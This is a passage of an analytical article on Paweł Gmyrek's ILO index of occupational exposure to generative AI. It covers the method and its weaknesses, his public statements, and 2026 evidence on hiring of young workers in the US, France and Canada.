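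Among professionals the pattern is reversed. Troszyński and colleagues found 41 per cent of male professionals in the top two gradients, compared with 23 per cent of women, presumably because more of the men work in computing and more of the women in teaching and health care. The Polish labour force survey is less detailed than the index, so the team used Eurostat data to estimate how many people work in each occupation within a broader category.

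The national survey, in December 2024, covered 3,200 people aged 15 and over, 2,168 of them in work. Among the workers, 9.4 per cent said that their employer had introduced generative AI, and another 19 per cent knew of plans to do so. But 16.7 per cent had used it at work in the past week, so at least 7 per cent had used it even though, as far as they knew, their employer had not introduced it. Only 8.1 per cent said that their employer had guidelines on its use.

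The interviews were consistent with this. Managers who used AI regularly often said they did so on their own initiative, and some described tools spreading from colleague to colleague until the whole team had them. But 42 of the 48 people interviewed individually were regular users, so the interviews provide little evidence about workplaces where AI use had not spread.

Clerical workers had the highest exposure scores, but only 33 per cent had used generative AI at work in the previous six months, compared with 45 per cent of professionals and 38 per cent of managers. Workers' expectations matched the index better than use did. Among those in the top two gradients, 29.8 per cent expected AI to change jobs in their industry greatly or completely within five years, compared with 17.1 per cent in occupations classed as not exposed. This modestly supports the ranking, since most of these workers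 had never seen the scores, though they may have drawn on the same public debate as the raters.

Two thirds of workers already using tools introduced by their employer wanted to use them more widely, while 41 per cent of those elsewhere opposed their introduction. Troszyński and colleagues suggested that workers think better of the technology once they have used it. Employers may also have introduced AI first where staff were already keen on it.

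### Model, prompt and rater

Exposure scores can be criticized for depending on the model that produces them, the wording of the prompt and the choice of human raters. Nobody can measure a task's "true" automation potential and use it to correct a score. The 2025 working paper itself contains much of the evidence for this criticism.

The three models had produced different scores when they rated the tasks without help. When GPT-4o and Gemini were given the workers' and experts' scores, their own scores correlated at 0.96 and differed by more than 0.2 on only three of the 608 tasks. Gmyrek and colleagues presented this as a gain in stability. The scores were more stable, but both models had received the same two numbers to choose between, and their scores would probably have matched as closely if those numbers had been wrong.

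The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.92 between occupational scores calculated from the ISCO-08 tasks and those from the Polish tasks, because the same model scored both lists using the same examples. The authors acknowledged that the exact scores in their collection were open to question, even though the predictions from it were stable.

They also tested the model on survey tasks that they had withheld from its examples. On average it missed the target by 0.05 for tasks that experts had reviewed and by 0.07 for the others. Language models had helped produce the targets, so the real errors may be larger. Some errors cancel out in an occupation's average, but even a small error can put an occupation near a boundary in the wrong gradient. General office clerks, with a mean of 0.60, are in Gradient 4, and secretaries, with 0.58, are in Gradient 3.

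The invoice clerk shows how context can distort a score. One of the clerk's seven tasks is to organize the workstation in line with safety, fire and ergonomic rules, and the model gave it 0.65. A roofer's task of organizing the workplace and the routes for materials received 0.25. Generative AI cannot rearrange an office or a building site, so the occupation's name or examples of other office work probably raised the clerk's score. Leaving the task out would barely change the clerk's average, so errors of this kind are hard to spot in the totals.

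Half of the workers who rated tasks in the survey had never used generative AI, and another quarter used it only a few times a year. Frequent users gave higher scores, as did people who expected AI to transform their occupation. The team considered giving more weight to better-informed raters but decided against it, partly because someone who predicts complete transformation may be well informed or merely anxious. For 91.5 per cent of the tasks, the respondents did not report doing anything similar in their own work, although APP's *1 in 4 jobs globally threatened by generative artificial intelligence* quoted Gmyrek as calling the index "a tool grounded in real-world jobs".

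The experts were better placed to catch mistakes such as the score for welding, but their scores were not independent of the workers' because they saw the workers' averages first. They may also have had more influence on the arbitration than the team intended. The working paper gives six examples, chosen from the largest revisions, and in all six the final score is closer to the experts' than to the workers'. In three of them, GPT-4o referred to the experts' figure as the "revised" score in its explanation, which suggests that the prompt did not treat the two groups quite equally.

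The human judgements therefore address the criticism only partly. They lowered some inflated clerical scores from 2023 and gave the models a common reference. But workers rated fewer than one in ten of the Polish tasks and experts about one in fifty, so most of the scores are still extrapolated by a model. The peer review was also not very distant from the project. Of the four reviewers named in the working paper, two worked at the ILO, one was at Troszyński's university, and the fourth, Santiago Garganta, had written the Latin American study with Gmyrek.

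The broad ranking, with clerical work at the top and manual work near the bottom, is much more certain than the position of any single occupation. All three models had produced it before people rated any tasks, and it also appeared in 2023. NASK's web page *How will generative AI affect the labour market?* lets people look up their own profession, and Gmyrek's interactive chart *Occupational exposure to Generative AI* shows the scores down to individual tasks. The team published all the ISCO-08 task scores, so other researchers can replace scores they doubt, or define the levels differently, and recalculate the results.

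## Interviews, talks and policy views, 2024 to 2026

Gmyrek has mostly spoken in public about studies he had recently published. On 9 April 2024, he and Berg presented their 2023 estimates in an ILO webinar. According to *ILO Webinar*, a recording republished by the labour blog Power At Work, they discussed how AI affects workers' power and how workplaces could use tools such as GPT-4 responsibly, and took questions from a live audience.

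The revised index led to a radio interview in 2025, in which Manjula Selvarajah, a technology columnist at the Canadian station CBC Radio One, asked Gmyrek about the findings, the method, and what governments, employers and workers should keep in mind. The ILO released the 25-minute conversation as a podcast, *CBC Radio One Interview* (2025), on 29 June. He also gave a written interview about jobs in Europe and beyond. It is undated but later than the index, and it is the fullest statement of his views in his own words. On 20 May 2026, exactly a year after the index was launched, he gave a half-hour talk at Infoshare called "Who Wins, Who Loses? Generative AI and the Unequal Transformation of Jobs". His public statements are about work rather than more capable future AI or its wider risks.

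### "Job transformation" and its limits

In the written interview, Gmyrek told eTrade for all that employment statistics "usually react slowly", while exposure gives an earlier sign of changes likely in the "mid-term". He did not say how many years that meant, which makes the claim hard to test. Steady employment in exposed jobs could mean that AI is having little effect or that the effect has not appeared yet.

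He also argued that an exposed occupation need not disappear, and that the outcome depends on whether employers adopt the technology and whether workers get the chance to learn it and adapt as their tasks change. He therefore expected "job transformation, not a 'job apocalypse.'" Gmyrek, Berg and their six co-authors (2025) had taken the same position in the working paper on the index, reasoning that most occupations include tasks that need a person.

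That reasoning explains why an occupation would survive, but not how many people would work in it. If software takes over half the work of ten clerks, the employer could keep all ten and handle more business, or keep five. Both outcomes count as transformation. The number of jobs depends largely on whether demand grows when the work becomes cheaper, which the exposure scores do not measure.

Gmyrek's ILO colleague Ekkehard Ernst, a macroeconomist, went further, saying in December 2025 that there was a clear tendency to overestimate AI's impact on the job market at this stage. Chen reported in *AI's Impact on Jobs Is Overstated, ILO Chief Economist Says* that Ernst accepted that AI was making it harder for young software engineers to find work, but considered such cases relatively minor. Gmyrek's claim was about the kind of change to expect, and he listed young people among the groups at risk.

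In the interview, Gmyrek said the share of women's jobs with the highest automation potential in rich countries had increased since 2023. His data don't establish an increase, because the two editions of the index are not comparable.

### Use at work since the Polish survey

Gmyrek said that workplaces still made limited use of generative AI, especially for anything beyond basic tasks, and that it was arriving "through the side door", faster than company strategies or rules. He cited the Polish survey of December 2024, in which more workers had used the technology in the past week than said their employer had introduced it. Almost half said their company had no plans to introduce it. More than two thirds had received no guidance, and only 2.1 per cent said their workplace had clearly stated what they should not use AI for. He found this surprising, since misuse can also harm the company.

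The figures on use are now old. A Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms between late February and early April 2026 found that 67 per cent of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, including those only experimenting with it (Genre and Parpais, 2026). The share was 64 per cent among firms with 20 to 49 employees and 83 per cent among those with at least 1,000. In Canada, 35.9 per cent of workers had used generative AI in their job or business in the year before March 2026, according to Statistics Canada data in Liang's *How AI is changing the workplace* (2026). The share ranged from 65.6 per cent in professional, scientific and technical services to 16.3 per cent in accommodation and food services.

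These numbers show that AI use is no longer a minority practice among French firms of this size. They do not show how fast use has grown since the Polish survey, because a French firm counts as a user even if only a few of its staff use AI, and the Canadian question covered a whole year, whereas the Polish figure of 16.7 per cent covered one week. Gmyrek's remark about basic tasks has held up better. French firms used AI mainly in support functions, and only 31 per cent of firms using AI said they had seen productivity gains. The most common main obstacle to wider use may be a practical one, as 38 per cent of firms cited a lack of use cases.

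Neither survey's headline figures separate approved use from use through private accounts, so they cannot show whether unapproved use continues. French employers have clearly begun to introduce the technology officially as well.

### Young workers and the evidence of 2026

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from January 2021 to June 2026 for a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. The sample has 3.5 to 5 million workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using GPT-4's ratings from the study by Eloundou and colleagues that Gmyrek had relied on in 2023.

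Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, while employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 per cent. So far, this supports Gmyrek's claim that exposed occupations need not disappear.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment has fallen by about 11 per cent since 2022 in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grown by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young people who worked in the exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 89, which is 19 per cent fewer than the 110 there would be if those jobs had kept pace. The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025, two months after the launch of the revised index. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

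Gmyrek was right that total employment reacts slowly, but data broken down by age had already begun to change. His index could not have shown this pattern, because it gives each occupation a single score, the same for a trainee as for someone with twenty years in the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at reproducing knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which new graduates have, than knowledge that comes from experience.

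Whether AI caused the gap is still disputed. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the differences between occupations predate ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen added in a summary of the revised paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring had become more sensitive to the choice of model. But the gap persists when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, and it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

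Remote work is a rival explanation. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler examined 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job postings from four English-speaking countries between 2017 and 2025. Jobs that people can do from home are often jobs that AI can help with. When the two researchers separated these characteristics, the effect of AI on early-career hiring largely disappeared, while that of remote work remained, according to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also controlled for remote work and still found a gap. Because these two large studies disagree, the American figures are better evidence of which workers are losing ground than of the cause.

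French data show a similar pattern in hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of 8 October 2026, compared young people's hires and departures in more and less exposed occupations. The underlying study, which the bank carried out with the business school HEC Paris, combined administrative records from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of firms' AI use. A language model rated the tasks of each occupation, taking into account the expertise, physical presence and human contact they require. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gave these changes for people aged 21 to 29 since November 2022:

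| Permanent contracts | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| New hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Contracts ended | −23% | −6% |

The fall in hiring amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the most exposed occupations. But fewer young people also left their jobs, so part of the fall may be because employers had fewer vacancies to fill. Total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

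Canada provides the strongest counter-evidence. In November 2026, Statistics Canada found little sign that AI had caused the decline in youth hiring, as MoneySense reported in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Mehdi and Frenette's earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of exposure to AI.

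The Bank of Canada found a growing risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations, mainly because unemployed people were taking longer to find such jobs. Workers lost or left these jobs at about the same rate as less exposed jobs. But the bank measured the rise from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, so generative AI cannot explain all of it.

The ILO sounded more worried in August 2026 than Ernst had in December. It put global youth unemployment at 12.4 per cent in 2025, or 67 million people aged 15 to 24, according to the Global Donor Platform for Rural Development's *Global Employment Trends for Youth 2026*. In Northern America the rate rose from 8.3 per cent in 2023 to 9.8 per cent in 2025, as HRD reported in *Global youth unemployment rises amid AI disruption*. The ILO blamed weak growth, a shortage of new jobs and geopolitical tensions as well as technology, so these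 totals show little about the effect of AI alone. But To Vima reported that the ILO was concerned about the office and administrative jobs in which young people have traditionally started out, which is about the same clerical work that tops Gmyrek's index.

### Remedies, and whom they reach

Gmyrek told eTrade for all that the main transformation was organizational as well as technological. He said employers could use AI to add to what their staff can do, or only to cut costs, monitor workers more closely and reduce their autonomy. He saw growing agreement among economists that the real productivity gains would come from adding to what staff can do rather than from cutting jobs. Genre and Parpais found, however, that French firms expect both larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

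The American data offer some indirect support for his distinction. The declines among young workers are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people use it more to complement their own work. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues based this classification on records of how people used Anthropic's Claude models, and those records do not show how employers introduced the technology or whether they consulted anyone.

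Consulting workers is central to Gmyrek's advice. He linked Polish workers' differing attitudes to AI to whether their employers had consulted them. Consultation may well help, but the published survey result is weak evidence for this. It compares workers already using tools from their employer with workers elsewhere, so it cannot isolate the effect of being consulted.

He also proposed retraining and digital skills training, income protection and help returning to work for people who lose their jobs, and clear guidance on prohibited uses. He thought that women, clerical workers, young people and older workers without digital skills needed particular attention. The evidence from 2026 supports his view most clearly for young people. The American study found that women are more exposed on average, but it treated any difference in outcomes as something to monitor. The study found no comparable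 gap for experienced workers, though payroll records don't show which of them lack digital skills.

In the United States and France, the adjustment has come mainly through young people not being hired, which is hard to address with the measures on this list. Income protection helps people who have lost a job, and consultation gives a voice to existing staff, who may prefer a hiring freeze to redundancies. Training could reach young people who were not hired, but it does not create vacancies. In 2023, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond raised a similar concern about office jobs that might never appear in poorer countries. The ILO addressed the gap more directly in its August report, calling on governments to renew their commitment to integrated youth employment strategies (Kanth, 2026).
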